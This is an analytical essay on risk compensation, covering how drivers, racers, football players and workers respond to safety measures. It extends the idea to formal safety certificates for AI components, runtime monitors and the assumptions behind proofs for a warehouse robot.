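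It is hard to measure the benefit of an airbag from records of fatal accidents, because they leave out every accident in which the airbag saved everyone. When a driver alone in her car hits a tree, the accident enters the records only if she dies, so the recorded death rate for such accidents is 100% with or without an airbag.

The insurance data do not have this problem. An undeployed airbag can't cause a collision, so the rise in collision claims must have another explanation. Drivers may have become more aggressive, or adding airbags may have attracted different buyers to those models. Hoffer himself later concluded, with Harless, that evidence of compensation was weaker or absent for equipment that only reduces injuries.

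Two experiments with seat belts are also hard to reconcile with Lund and O'Neill's argument. Streff and Geller (1988) had people drive go-karts around a track, and those who started without a belt sped up once they wore one. Janssen (1994) had people drive a 105-kilometre motorway route in the Netherlands. Those who did not normally wear belts drove faster when they had to wear one. In a follow-up, new wearers still drove faster and were more inclined to follow the car ahead closely.

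A driver can't tell from wearing a belt how well it would protect her in a crash. But if she has just driven without one, she can feel the strap holding her in place, and that contrast may be enough to make her feel safer. This would explain why people who had always worn belts showed no sign of compensating. It doesn't explain why the test-track drivers Evans cites kept to the same speeds when they started or stopped wearing a belt.

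As a rule of thumb, people seem to respond more reliably to measures that prevent accidents, such as better brakes, than to measures that reduce injuries, such as belts or airbags. But a person can feel safer without any accurate feedback, so a designer who assumes that drivers will ignore an airbag may be wrong about some of them.

### Trusting a measure too much

People may have felt much safer at painted crosswalks than they were. Herms (1972) compared 400 painted crossings with 400 unpainted ones and found about twice the risk per user at the painted ones. Of the 177 pedestrians hit at the painted crossings, 18 died, and of the 31 hit at the unpainted ones, 3 died.

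Evans called the study large and well executed, and took it as clear evidence that a safety measure had reduced safety. Evans's explanation, that pedestrians felt safer at painted crossings and took less care, is less certain than the collision figures, because those figures don't measure how safe pedestrians felt. Children and elderly people might prefer painted crossings. If they are also more likely to be hit wherever they cross, the risk per user would be higher at painted crossings even if the paint made nobody careless. To test Evans's explanation, researchers would have to observe whether the same people look less carefully, or step out sooner, after a crossing is painted.

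The economist W. Kip Viscusi proposed a similar mechanism for medicine bottles in *The Lulling Effect* (1984), which examined how child-resistant packaging affected accidental swallowing of aspirin and other painkillers. The caps are commonly called "childproof", a name that encourages too much trust and that Hedlund put in quotation marks. A parent who trusts the cap may leave the bottle on the kitchen table instead of locking it away. Such a parent might also become careless with medicines in ordinary bottles, so counting only aspirin poisonings could miss some of the harm.

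That wider count is hard to interpret. If families switch from aspirin to another painkiller, aspirin poisonings will fall and poisonings from the other drug will rise, whatever kind of cap the bottles have. Critics also have strong evidence that the caps work, including the official American estimate, cited by O'Neill and Williams, that they prevented more than 700 child deaths.

Both sides may be partly right, because swallowing a medicine and dying from it are different outcomes. If a cap takes a toddler several minutes to open, he may still get into the bottle, but he will have swallowed fewer tablets by the time his father comes back. The number of children who swallow aspirin could therefore stay the same while the number who die falls. In that case, lulling could be real but cancel only part of the cap's benefit.

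Adaptive cruise control is a clearer example of misplaced trust, because researchers knew exactly where the protection stopped. The system keeps a car a set time behind slower traffic, but the versions they studied did not detect stationary objects. In a driving simulator, Nilsson (1995) had drivers approach a stationary queue. Those using the system knew about its limits, but they reacted too late and hit the queue more often than drivers without it. Nilsson thought they had expected it to handle the situation.

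Stanton and colleagues (1997) tested what happened when the system failed, and four of their 12 drivers hit the vehicle in front. Before the failure, the drivers had gone no faster and followed no closer with the system than without it, so a study that measured only speed and following distance would have found no adaptation.

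## Motivation to change and control over behaviour

A driver who trusts her adaptive cruise control may still drive as before, either because she has nothing to gain by changing or because she isn't free to change. Hedlund's last two conditions, motivation and control, cover these two cases. A safety measure gives people a margin, such as a few extra metres to stop in. Motivation is what they gain by using up that margin, whether in time, output, comfort or thrills, and control is their freedom to use it up.

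Motivation to change and control over behaviour can each be present without the other. Suppose a company fits better brakes to four vans, and all four drivers notice the brakes and feel safer.

- A courier earns a fee for each parcel and chooses her own speed, so she has both the motive and the control.
- A second courier earns the same fee, but a limiter holds his van to its old top speed. He has the motive without the control.
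- A gardener earns an hourly wage and carries plants that fall over if she corners quickly. She has the control without the motive.
- A shuttle driver has a limiter and a fixed timetable, and if he arrived early he would only have to wait. He has neither.

Under Hedlund's rules, only the first courier is likely to drive faster. How much faster depends on what else she values. Vrolix describes a model by Dulisse in which a driver trades part of any extra safety for other things she wants, such as speed. Dulisse expected some drivers to respond strongly and others not at all.

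### Racing drivers

Racing drivers have an unusually direct motive to take risks, because a driver who squeezes through a narrow gap gains places at once. Races are also easier to compare than ordinary journeys. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) quotes the economist Russell Sobel as saying he could observe the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer.

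Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used records from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing association. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that the records ran from 1972 to 1993 and that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. The economists also found that five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, had more accidents as the cars improved, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects bolder drivers joining the sport.

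*Safer Cars and NASCAR* (Microeconomics and Behaviour, 2010) includes a passage from the study showing that total injuries still fell. If injuries rise in proportion to reckless driving, a car that is 10% safer but driven 2% more recklessly leaves 0.9 × 1.02, or about 92%, of the original injuries, so f is about −0.18.

Later data suggest a somewhat larger response. Andrew Maness studied 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013 and found that a 10% improvement in safety raised recklessness by up to 3.8%, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014). On the same assumption, f is about −0.34. Maness also estimated that the HANS device (a head-and-neck restraint), new barriers and a redesigned car together increased the number of wrecked cars by 3.6%.

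Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, likewise found more accidents on the track after a major safety regulation. Ross (2009), in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*, explains that they focused on the HANS device, a neck restraint that Sobel and Nesbit's data did not cover. This result is hard to reconcile with Lund and O'Neill's argument about feedback, because the device helps only during a crash. Perhaps racing drivers respond to it because they crash, and watch others crash, often enough to learn what it does. They also have much more to gain from riskier driving than a commuter with an airbag does.

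*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One's safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which suggests a complete offset (an f of about −1). The estimated response was stronger when the analysis covered only changes in the chance of dying in a given accident, which is again the opposite of what Lund and O'Neill would expect.

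A racing driver who is unhurt in a crash has still lost the race and damaged an expensive car. A neck restraint doesn't reduce those losses, which may be why the NASCAR drivers offset only part of the added safety by taking more risks. O'Neill and Williams made the same point about airbags, which don't reduce repair bills.

These figures may not be an upper limit for ordinary drivers, even though ordinary drivers have weaker motives. Racing drivers had little room to go faster because they were already close to the limits of their cars, while a commuter could usually drive much faster. Racing accidents can also become more common for other reasons, such as cars becoming more evenly matched and racing closer together.

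### Padded caps in American football

Football players also gain directly from taking risks, since a harder tackle is more likely to stop an opponent. *Concussed* (Rubenstein and Nesbit, 2025) studies Guardian Caps, padded shells that players wear over their helmets. In the manufacturer's laboratory tests, a cap absorbed 11% to 12% of the force of a hit, and two caps together absorbed about 20%. In 2022 the National Football League (NFL) required players in certain positions, such as linemen, to wear the caps in preseason practice. It later extended the rule to more positions and to practices throughout the season. The league reported that concussions in practice fell by 52% among players wearing caps.

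Rubenstein and Nesbit suspected that players who got used to hitting hard in practice would keep doing so in games, where they no longer wore the caps. So they compared the positions under the rule with other positions, before and after it took effect. The positions under the rule had about 0.07 more concussions per team per game relative to the others, or roughly 36 a season across the league. Knee and ankle injuries showed no such pattern.

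If their explanation is right, this is a particularly harmful kind of risk compensation, because the habit outlasts the protection. However, the data include no measure of how players tackled. They also cover only one season before the rule, which isn't enough to check whether the two groups of positions were already diverging. Team doctors may also have started looking harder for concussions among linemen after the league singled them out.

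In two small studies of college players, the caps made no measurable difference to head impacts. If so, the caps gave players little real protection for riskier play to offset, and any extra risk would have come from a false sense of security.

People may also go without protection because it is uncomfortable. When the league let players wear the caps in games in 2024, only seven did so in the first three weeks. Some players complained about the caps' weight, heat or look, even though they themselves would suffer most from a concussion.

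### The go-kart experiment

Racing drivers and football players choose a dangerous job, so an experiment on students is a useful complement. Streff (1986), in *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*, details the go-kart study he later published with his supervisor, Scott Geller. He randomly assigned 56 psychology students to four groups. One group wore a belt throughout, one never did, one took it off halfway, and one put it on halfway. Each student drove two practice laps and then two sets of 15 laps around a clay oval about 100 metres long.

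Streff asked the students to drive quickly but at a comfortable speed. They received course credit for taking part, so going faster presumably brought them little except enjoyment. All the groups sped up with practice, but those who put on a belt halfway through sped up more than those who wore one throughout. Geller adds in the trade magazine ISHN that the students felt safer after buckling up. Those who took off their belts felt less safe but did not slow down.

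The experiment is weaker evidence of risk compensation than its frequent citation as proof suggests. The natural comparison is between students who started unbelted and then buckled up and students who stayed unbelted throughout. Streff found no significant difference in how much these two groups sped up. The students who buckled up had also been the slowest group in the first half, perhaps by chance, so they had more room to improve. When he compared only the lap times in the second half, he found no effect of the belts.

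Streff checked whether the students kept to the middle of one turn, and they strayed from it only 28 times in 1,680 laps. They may have been driving faster without driving less accurately, which is a fairly mild form of risk-taking.

### Why comparing people with themselves gives a different answer

Streff found no sign of compensation when he compared students who wore belts with students who did not. Comparing the two halves of each student's session gave a different answer, for at least two possible reasons.

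People differ a lot in how fast they drive, and this can hide a small effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that lap times typically vary by 2 seconds between students and that a belt makes each student 0.5 seconds faster. If 28 students wear belts and 28 do not, chance alone will typically produce a difference of about 0.5 seconds between the group averages, so the effect is easy to miss. The researcher can instead compare how much students improve from the first half to the second. If those improvements vary by only 0.5 seconds between students, chance differences in average improvement between two groups of 14 are typically only about 0.2 seconds, and the effect is much easier to detect. The researcher still needs a group whose belt use doesn't change, to show how much people improve through practice.

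Streff favoured the explanation that a belt makes people feel safer only by contrast with driving without one. If he is right, much of the response to a belt law should fade as drivers who do not remember travelling without belts replace those who do.

Outside experiments, comparisons between belt wearers and non-wearers can also mislead, because people choose whether to buckle up. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (von Buseck, Evans and colleagues, 1980) found that people without belts followed other cars more closely than people with them. This could be because cautious people are more likely to wear belts. For example, habitual wearers might average 100 km/h, while non-wearers average 110 km/h without a belt and 113 km/h with one. Comparing the two groups would suggest that belts slow people down by 10 km/h, but comparing the non-wearers' speeds with and without belts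 would show that belts speed them up by 3 km/h.

In Janssen's *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour*, Dutch drivers who did not normally wear seat belts drove 10 kilometres of motorway (a later summary gives 105) twice, once with a belt and once without. They also made a double lane change and braked in front of a fixed obstacle. According to Geller, they drove faster, changed lanes at higher speeds and braked later when they wore belts.

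These results are harder to apply to other drivers, although a Dutch magazine article, *Automobilist met gordel voelt zich veilig en rijdt onveiliger* (Emous, 1990), reports the conclusion as if it applied to drivers in general. The habitual wearers in Janssen's study always kept their belts on, so the study couldn't show how belts affected them. The non-wearers had resisted wearing belts and may have been unusual in other ways too. They still matter for belt laws, because a law mainly changes what non-wearers do.

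### When one precaution leads to another

A precaution can also make people more careful in other ways. *Because It Can Help Us Maintain Safer Workplaces* (de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, 2023) describes an experiment with pizza-delivery drivers. At one shop, drivers helped set a goal of stopping completely at 80% or more of intersections. At another, management set the same goal. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped set it also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. The article attributes this to their feeling that they had a choice.

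This would be behavioural adaptation in the careful direction, with f above 0. But if the experiment compared only one shop of each kind, as the description suggests, any other difference between the shops, such as a stricter manager or quieter streets, could explain the result. The article's other example, the early pandemic study of people who chose to wear masks, is no stronger as evidence.

The pizza drivers may also provide no evidence against risk compensation. Better brakes give a driver a margin that she can use to save time. A goal of stopping completely gives her no such margin, because she becomes safer only by giving up time. A person could easily become more careful after adopting such a goal and still drive faster after getting better brakes.

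Choice may still affect how people respond to safety measures. Janssen's non-wearers drove faster after buckling up at an experimenter's request, as de la Garza and colleagues would predict, but the unfamiliar feeling of a belt explains this equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a new device to a random half of participants and offer it to the other half, who could refuse. If nearly everyone offered the device accepted it, the groups would differ mainly in whether they had felt free to refuse.

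### Control over one behaviour at a time

Hedlund's rule about control is true almost by definition for the behaviour being controlled, such as the top speed of the courier with the limiter. But the courier may still change behaviour that nobody controls, such as how closely he watches the road.

A brief lapse in attention can cancel the benefit of better brakes. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops about 48 metres after the brakes engage. Brakes that are 10% stronger shorten that distance by a little over 4 metres. If the driver reacts 0.16 seconds later because he was glancing at a parcel label, he loses all of that gain, and the limiter cannot prevent the delay.

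In the cruise-control experiment by Stanton and colleagues, some drivers went no faster with the system on but crashed when it failed, so a check on speed would have missed the danger. Munich's taxi drivers also responded to antilock brakes in part by becoming less attentive. Neither finding shows how much less attentive drivers became, or whether they would have stayed more attentive if they had been free to speed.

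Wilde's theory and Peltzman's differ on what a driver with better brakes does if he cannot speed up. According to Wilde, he will look for some other way to restore his target risk. In Peltzman's economic model, he changes only the behaviours that are worth changing. Looking away from the road doesn't get his parcels delivered any sooner, so he will do it only if it has some other benefit, such as relieving boredom, and the brakes make it seem safer. To test this, researchers could fix everyone's speed, vary the brakes, and record where drivers look. Wilde's theory predicts that attention will fall until risk returns to its old level, while Peltzman's model allows it to fall a little or not at all.

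Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, come closest to testing the importance of control. They suggested that some earlier studies had found no return to the old level of risk because people in those settings had no way to restore it. When participants in a simulation were given suitable behaviours to adjust, they more than compensated on some of them. This supports Hedlund's view that people need a way to respond, but it does not establish that total risk rose, because people can overcompensate in one behaviour without changing another.

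A car maker could also try to control drivers' attention by reminding them to watch the road. But a system that checks for a hand on the steering wheel cannot detect a driver who is daydreaming with his hand on it. Drivers may also become less likely to heed reminders. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites research by Naujoks and colleagues in which false or unnecessary alarms from a warning system made drivers less inclined to obey it.

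Drivers can also respond by travelling more. The same paper cites a study in which older drivers with a collision-warning system drove for many more hours and much farther than before. This may have raised their risk per year, though an older person who feels able to visit friends again may think that worth the extra risk.

### Warning systems and speeding tickets in Israel

The paper's main study covers three kinds of warning system that leave drivers in full control of their speed. They alert the driver when the car drifts out of its lane, gets too close to the vehicle ahead or comes near a pedestrian or cyclist. The researchers matched the 132,901 speeding tickets recorded in Israel for 2018 to 2.6 million cars of 6,318 models, allowing for the type of car, the number of each model on the road and how far people drove them. Models with a warning system had about 11% to 14% more speeding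 tickets, depending on the system.

The researchers then used parking tickets as a sign of which drivers tended to break rules. Among models with no parking tickets, the warning systems made no significant difference to speeding. The link between the systems and speeding was stronger for models with more parking tickets. For a model with 25 parking tickets in the year, the estimates imply about 10% more speeding tickets with the lane warning than without it.

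This pattern fits Hedlund's third condition quite well. All the drivers were free to speed, but perhaps only some wanted to enough to risk a fine. The study concluded that compensation was visible among people prone to violations but not among the rest.

However, the data describe models of car, not individual drivers. A driver with several parking tickets may never speed, while someone else with the same model gets all the speeding tickets. The number of parking tickets is also a poor measure of how law-abiding a model's drivers are, because common models get more of them. A model with 30,000 cars and 100 parking tickets counts as more prone to violations than one with 100 cars and a single ticket, although it has only a third as many tickets per car. The researchers allowed for the number of cars when predicting speeding, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the strength of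 the link still depends on the raw number of parking tickets.

Differences between buyers may also affect the result, because someone who pays extra for a newer, better-equipped car may get a more powerful engine along with the warnings. The study is therefore useful evidence that people respond differently, but weak evidence that the warnings caused anyone to speed.

Other studies of driver assistance cited in the paper had mixed results. One found no evidence that an integrated collision-warning system changed how often people braked hard, while a simulator study found that assistance systems led to riskier driving. Yue and colleagues estimated that such systems might be almost 50% less effective in practice than under ideal conditions, but would still prevent 13% to 30% of crashes. Their estimate reflects the systems' technical limits and how many people adopt and use them, so the gap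 does not measure risk compensation.

### When one person gains and another is exposed

The drivers in these studies mostly chose their own speed and bore much of the danger themselves. In an organisation, one person may decide how to use the added safety margin while another faces the risk. Racing already shows some of this split, since Pope and Tollison found that the new safety regulation increased the risk to spectators and pit crews. Building Speed adds that more crashes with fewer injuries should help NASCAR attract fans who enjoy watching crashes but don't want anyone to get hurt.

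Building sites have a similar problem. De la Garza and colleagues had people fit shingles to a real sloping roof while a virtual environment made it seem 20 feet above the ground. With guardrails and a fall-arrest system, participants stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent longer exposed to a fall. Their risk-taking rose by as much as 55%, although the danger of a 20-foot fall was simulated. On a real site, taking these risks might also help workers finish sooner, which would benefit whoever was paying for their time.

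A hypothetical contractor has four roofers, each with a 10 in 100,000 chance of a serious fall per day. At their usual pace of five days per roof, harnesses would halve that daily risk to 5 in 100,000. The contractor decides that the harnesses make it safe to finish in four days, and hurrying raises the daily risk to 8 in 100,000. Each roofer's risk per roof falls from 50 in 100,000 to 32, a 36% reduction instead of 50%, so f is −0.28.

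But the roofers start another roof on the fifth day. Over 200 working days a year, each one's chance of a serious fall drops from about 2% to 1.6%, when it could have dropped to 1%. Measured per year, f is −0.6. The improvement looks much larger to the contractor, who measures safety per roof.

Making the contractor pay for injuries would weaken his motive to hurry the roofers but might not remove it. Hurrying raises each roofer's risk of a serious fall by 7 in 100,000 per roof. If a serious fall costs €2 million, the expected cost for all four roofers is €560. If he pays each of them €200 a day, finishing a day early saves him €800, so hurrying them still saves him €240 on average.

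Anyone who considered only the workers would not predict the contractor's response, as with the delivery manager who shortened her drivers' rounds. The same mistake is possible with a certified AI component if the operator sets the workload and the component's users bear the consequences of errors. A researcher who only filmed the roofers might make the opposite mistake and conclude from their hurry that harnesses had made them careless.

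## What a formal safety certificate for an AI component says

A harness still gives a roofer some protection when he hurries. A formal safety certificate for an AI component is less forgiving, because it guarantees nothing once its assumptions fail. Its logical form is

if A, then P

where P is the proved property and A stands for all the assumptions together. "If the load is under 20 kg, the shelf will not break" has the same form. Putting 50 kg on the shelf can't make that statement false, whether or not the shelf breaks. Only a shelf that breaks under a lighter load would refute it.

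The proof is machine-checkable, meaning a computer program can verify every step. That program can be as short as a few hundred lines of code, according to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), so people can trust the result without understanding the proof. But the program confirms only that P follows from A, and somebody still has to check whether A is true.

### World model, specification and verifier

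Dalrymple, Skalse and their 15 co-authors argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical AI system, because testers may simply miss the dangerous cases. They propose "guaranteed safe" AI, which combines three parts:

- a world model, which describes what could happen after each thing the AI does;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

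In the formal definition, the AI's way of choosing actions is a policy π. The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of completing a shift without a collision. The verifier calculates or estimates that score, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, such as 0.9999 or higher. A complete certificate would therefore have to identify the component, the world model, the specification and the proved score, and include a proof that others can check.

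The world model returns a set of distributions because some things, including people, are too hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the behaviours a person might show and requiring the proof to cover each one, without estimating which are likely. A proof for a self-driving car might cover other drivers following at any distance above one second. If drivers later follow at half a second, the proof no longer covers them. The paper mentions a similar problem with road tests, whose results may stop applying if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

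### Proving that an output stays the same

Some certificates need no world model, because they concern only a component's inputs and outputs. A robustness certificate for a neural network that labels images starts from one image x and a distance ε. It guarantees that

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i, then the network gives x′ the same label as x.

Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 2/255 lets each value change by up to two steps in either direction. Even a tiny image with 3,072 colour values has 5 to the power of 3,072 variants, far too many to test one by one.

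Verifiers calculate limits on the output instead. For example, a toy network might report a person whenever its score, 0.5 + max(0, x) − x, is positive, where x can be anything from −1 to 1. The term max(0, x) can be as low as 0 and −x can be as low as −1, so a rough calculation shows only that the score is at least −0.5, which doesn't prove that it is always positive. This limit is too low because the calculation treats the two terms separately. Splitting the range at zero gives a better one. The score is 0.5 − x when x is negative, which is more than 0.5, and exactly 0.5 otherwise, so the network reports a person throughout the range. Real networks contain thousands of terms like max(0, x), and each one can double the number of cases, so verifiers often run out of time.

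The most successful tools in the field's annual competition combine better versions of these two steps. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters. Participants voted on which sets of problems to include, so the 94% isn't a success rate for networks in general.

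Making a network robust still greatly reduces its accuracy. One network trained to be robust labelled 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. The winning tool, given up to 1,000 seconds per photograph, could prove that the label was both correct and stable at an ε of 2/255 for only 66.0% of the photographs. A similar network trained for an ε of 8/255 labelled 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% had labels that were provably correct and stable.

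These proofs also cover less than the word "robust" suggests. A network that mistakes a worker for a coat stand may still have a valid certificate, which guarantees the same mistake on every nearly identical image. The changes a proof allows for can also be physically tiny. One set of competition problems covers an indoor robot's camera moving by about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot travelling at 2 m/s covers in five millionths of a second. Another set is about chatbot safety, but the network being verified has only about 4,000 parameters and classifies sentences that a separate language model has already converted into numbers.

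The competition's verdicts also aren't all certificates. The organisers want tools to produce a proof when they declare that a property holds, but don't yet require it. Until they do, users have to trust the tools, which make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for an early prototype with a known bug. The runner-up had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Checkable proofs would let users rely on its results without having to trust that code.

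### Overriding unsafe actions

A runtime monitor can provide a guarantee without anyone verifying the neural network. The network proposes an action, and the monitor checks it before the machine carries it out. If the action could lead to an unsafe situation, a simpler backup controller takes over. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a co-author of the framework, describes one such design, called the black-box simplex architecture.

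Let R be the set of situations from which the backup can always bring the machine to a safe stop. The monitor allows an action only if every situation that could follow, according to the world model, is also in R. The machine starts in R and every allowed action keeps it there, so the backup can stop it safely whenever the monitor rejects an action. This proof holds whatever action the network proposes, so the network can be as large and opaque as its designers like.

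The argument depends on the world model. If something happens that the model rules out, the machine may already be outside R when the backup takes over.

### The safe distance of a warehouse robot

The assumptions have to be precise. In an invented example, a warehouse robot moves at 2 m/s, takes 0.25 seconds to react to a worker and then brakes at 2 m/s².

- While reacting, it travels 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 m.
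- Braking takes 2 ÷ 2 = 1 second and another 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 m.
- It therefore stops 1.5 m and 1.25 seconds after detecting the worker.
- A worker walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.5 × 1.25 = 1.875 m in that time.

The robot and the worker together need 1.5 + 1.875 = 3.375 m. The certificate can therefore guarantee that the robot will have stopped by the time they meet, provided that:

- the robot detects the worker at least 3.375 m away;
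- the worker approaches at no more than 1.5 m/s;
- the robot reacts and brakes as specified.

The worker can still walk into the stationary robot, since the property covers only whether the robot has stopped.

Now suppose that workers step out from behind a shelf 2.5 m in front of the robot. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover these workers because it applies only to detection at 3.375 m or more. The robot needs only 1.5 m to stop, so it will still stop in time for anyone who stands still or approaches at up to 0.8 m/s. But a worker who keeps walking towards it at 1.5 m/s will collide with it while it is still moving at about 0.9 m/s.

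A monitor would not help if its world model also assumed that nobody appears within 3.375 m. It would let the robot pass the shelf at full speed and make it brake only once the worker was visible. The designers could instead assume that someone might step out from behind any shelf 2.5 m away. Limiting the robot to 1.5 m/s near shelves would then be enough, because at that speed the robot and the worker together cover only about 2.44 m before the robot stops. The robot would take longer on every trip past a shelf.

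The calculation also assumes that the robot detects the worker. A robustness certificate for the robot's camera network would not justify this assumption, because it wouldn't establish that the network recognises a worker in the first place.

### The proof and its summary

Few people in the warehouse will ever read the proof. They will see a sales claim, a notice on a screen or a label on the robot, and any change in their behaviour will be a response to that summary. These invented examples show what a summary might leave out:

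| Reader | Summary | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse owner | "Mathematically proven to avoid collisions" | All the assumptions |
| Shift manager | "Certified at speeds up to 2 m/s" | How far away and how fast the workers can be |
| Worker | "This robot stops for people" | It may not stop in time for someone who steps out close to it |

Each summary turns "if A, then P" into something close to "P". A summary can also exaggerate P, for example by describing a robot as "certified safe" when the proof covers only its braking. Neither mistake changes the proof, so rechecking the proof by computer will not reveal it.

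A summary short enough to fit on a label can still include the assumption that matters most to its reader, such as "May not stop in time if you step out within 3.5 m". The shift manager needs more detail because she decides where to stack the shelves and how fast people have to work.

In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to make formal proofs cheaper with AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's director, Ammann, expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She also wants a proof's claims to remain intact when the proof passes from one organisation to another, such as from a manufacturer to a regulator. The programme is funding research on both problems, so neither has a ready solution.

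### How much of the physical world can proofs cover?

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that a proof about the physical world is really about a simplified model of it. His example was the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof showed that the software would run as designed, but didn't cover the landing itself or the possibility of a short circuit in the computer. He also thought that useful guarantees about physical systems would require impossibly detailed measurements of their starting conditions.

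*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be true without being exact. For example, engineers may not be able to predict a machine's exact temperature but may know that it will stay below 50 degrees. If the proof works for every temperature below 50, they don't need an exact prediction or complete measurements. The robot's certificate likewise covers every walking speed up to 1.5 m/s.

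This meets the demand for precision well, but it does not explain how anyone knows the limit is right. No proof can establish that warehouse workers never run. If the designers allow for people running at 3 m/s, the safe distance grows to 5.25 m. If they allow for someone appearing right in front of the robot at any moment, it can never move. Wider assumptions are more likely to be true, but they make the robot less useful, so its owner has a reason to prefer narrow ones.

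Dickson also expected guarantees to last only for short periods. A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how a guarantee weakens over time. If the world model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, the system meets its specification for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and an ε of 1 in 10,000, that is 99.4% over a minute but only about 70% over an hour. These are minimums, so the robot may do much better, but the proof cannot show that it will.

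The reply to Dickson is that a monitor needs to look only a few steps ahead, and that operators can verify a system for a limited time and then verify it again. This makes the proofs easier to find, but the risk of error still builds up because the robot relies on its world model at every step.

Monitoring could catch some of these errors. The reply cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, so the researchers approximated it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody had proved how accurate the approximation was, but a monitor could compare the robot's predictions with what happened and switch to a backup if they diverged. This works only if the divergence shows up early enough. In the warehouse, the first sign that the model is wrong may be a worker 2.5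 m away, and by then even the backup may be unable to stop in time.

The two sides disagree less about certainty than it first appears. Dickson criticised supporters for promising failure rates of 0%, but the reply also defends weaker guarantees, such as a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. Dickson also asked how anyone could know that an actual machine matches the one in the proof. The reply suggests cryptographic authentication and secure hardware, though Ammann acknowledges that adapting such methods needs more work.

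The reply's most important concession for the warehouse is that the approach is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. It also rules out chatbots as a promising use. Electricity grids and supply chains are a better fit, partly because engineers already understand them well. Ammann's list of possible applications still includes robots in human environments. Such a robot might get a useful certificate if its safety depends only on something with a physical limit, such as how fast a person can run. It is much harder to put a limit on how carelessly someone might step into an aisle.

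ARIA's priorities suggest that proofs will cover software well before they cover busy warehouses. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026 Ammann thought timely international agreement had become less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) had already dropped a planned machine-learning phase because it expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary capabilities anyway. It moved the £18 million set aside for that phase into tools for modelling and proof.

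There is good evidence that proofs can protect software. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce such proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Such a proof could show that hackers cannot take over the warehouse robot, but it would not make the robot stop any sooner.

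Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This helps an engineer or regulator who can read the certificate and ask whether anyone ever steps out at 2.5 m. The worker behind the shelf benefits only if somebody has asked that question or the label warns her.

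## Which conditions the certificates meet

A label may make the worker behind the shelf more careful, but it could also make her less careful. Suppose workers cross the robot's path 10,000 times a year. In 9,500 ordinary crossings, the robot detects the worker at the safe distance of 3.375 m or more and the certificate's other assumptions hold too. In the remaining 500, someone steps out closer than that. Without the verified stop, the robot touches a worker in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary crossings and 1 of every 100 close ones, which gives

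9,500 × 0.001 + 500 × 0.01 = 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 contacts a year.

For simplicity, assume that the verified stop prevents every contact in ordinary crossings and none in close ones. If nobody changes their behaviour, 5 contacts remain, so the engineering effect is a 66% reduction. But if people trust the robot more and close crossings double to 1,000, there are 10 contacts. The realised effect is then a 31% reduction, and f is about −0.53. At 1,450 close crossings there is no reduction, although the proof is still correct.

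Every 95 extra close crossings cancel a tenth of the gain, so a change in fewer than 1 in 100 crossings matters. Whether people would change their behaviour that much depends on their role. In the warehouse, the end users are workers who load the robot and work around it. Operators supervise several robots from a desk and can halt them. The firm runs the warehouse, and the developers built the robot. A visiting lorry driver who walks across the floor is a bystander. Hedlund's conditions may hold for some of these groups but not others.

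### Who knows about the certificate

Nobody can tell from watching the robot that its stop has been formally verified. In this respect, the proof is more like a beam in a car door than like antilock brakes, which drivers can feel working. If 50 workers share the crossings equally, each makes 190 ordinary crossings a year. Without the verified stop, the robot would touch each worker about once every five years during those crossings, so a worker would need many years to notice the improvement.

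Developers know about the proof because they wrote or commissioned it. The firm probably knows too, because the certificate helps sell the robot. Operators and end users know only if someone tells them or they read a label, and the lorry driver is unlikely to read one before he walks past. Visibility therefore depends mostly on how the certificate is announced.

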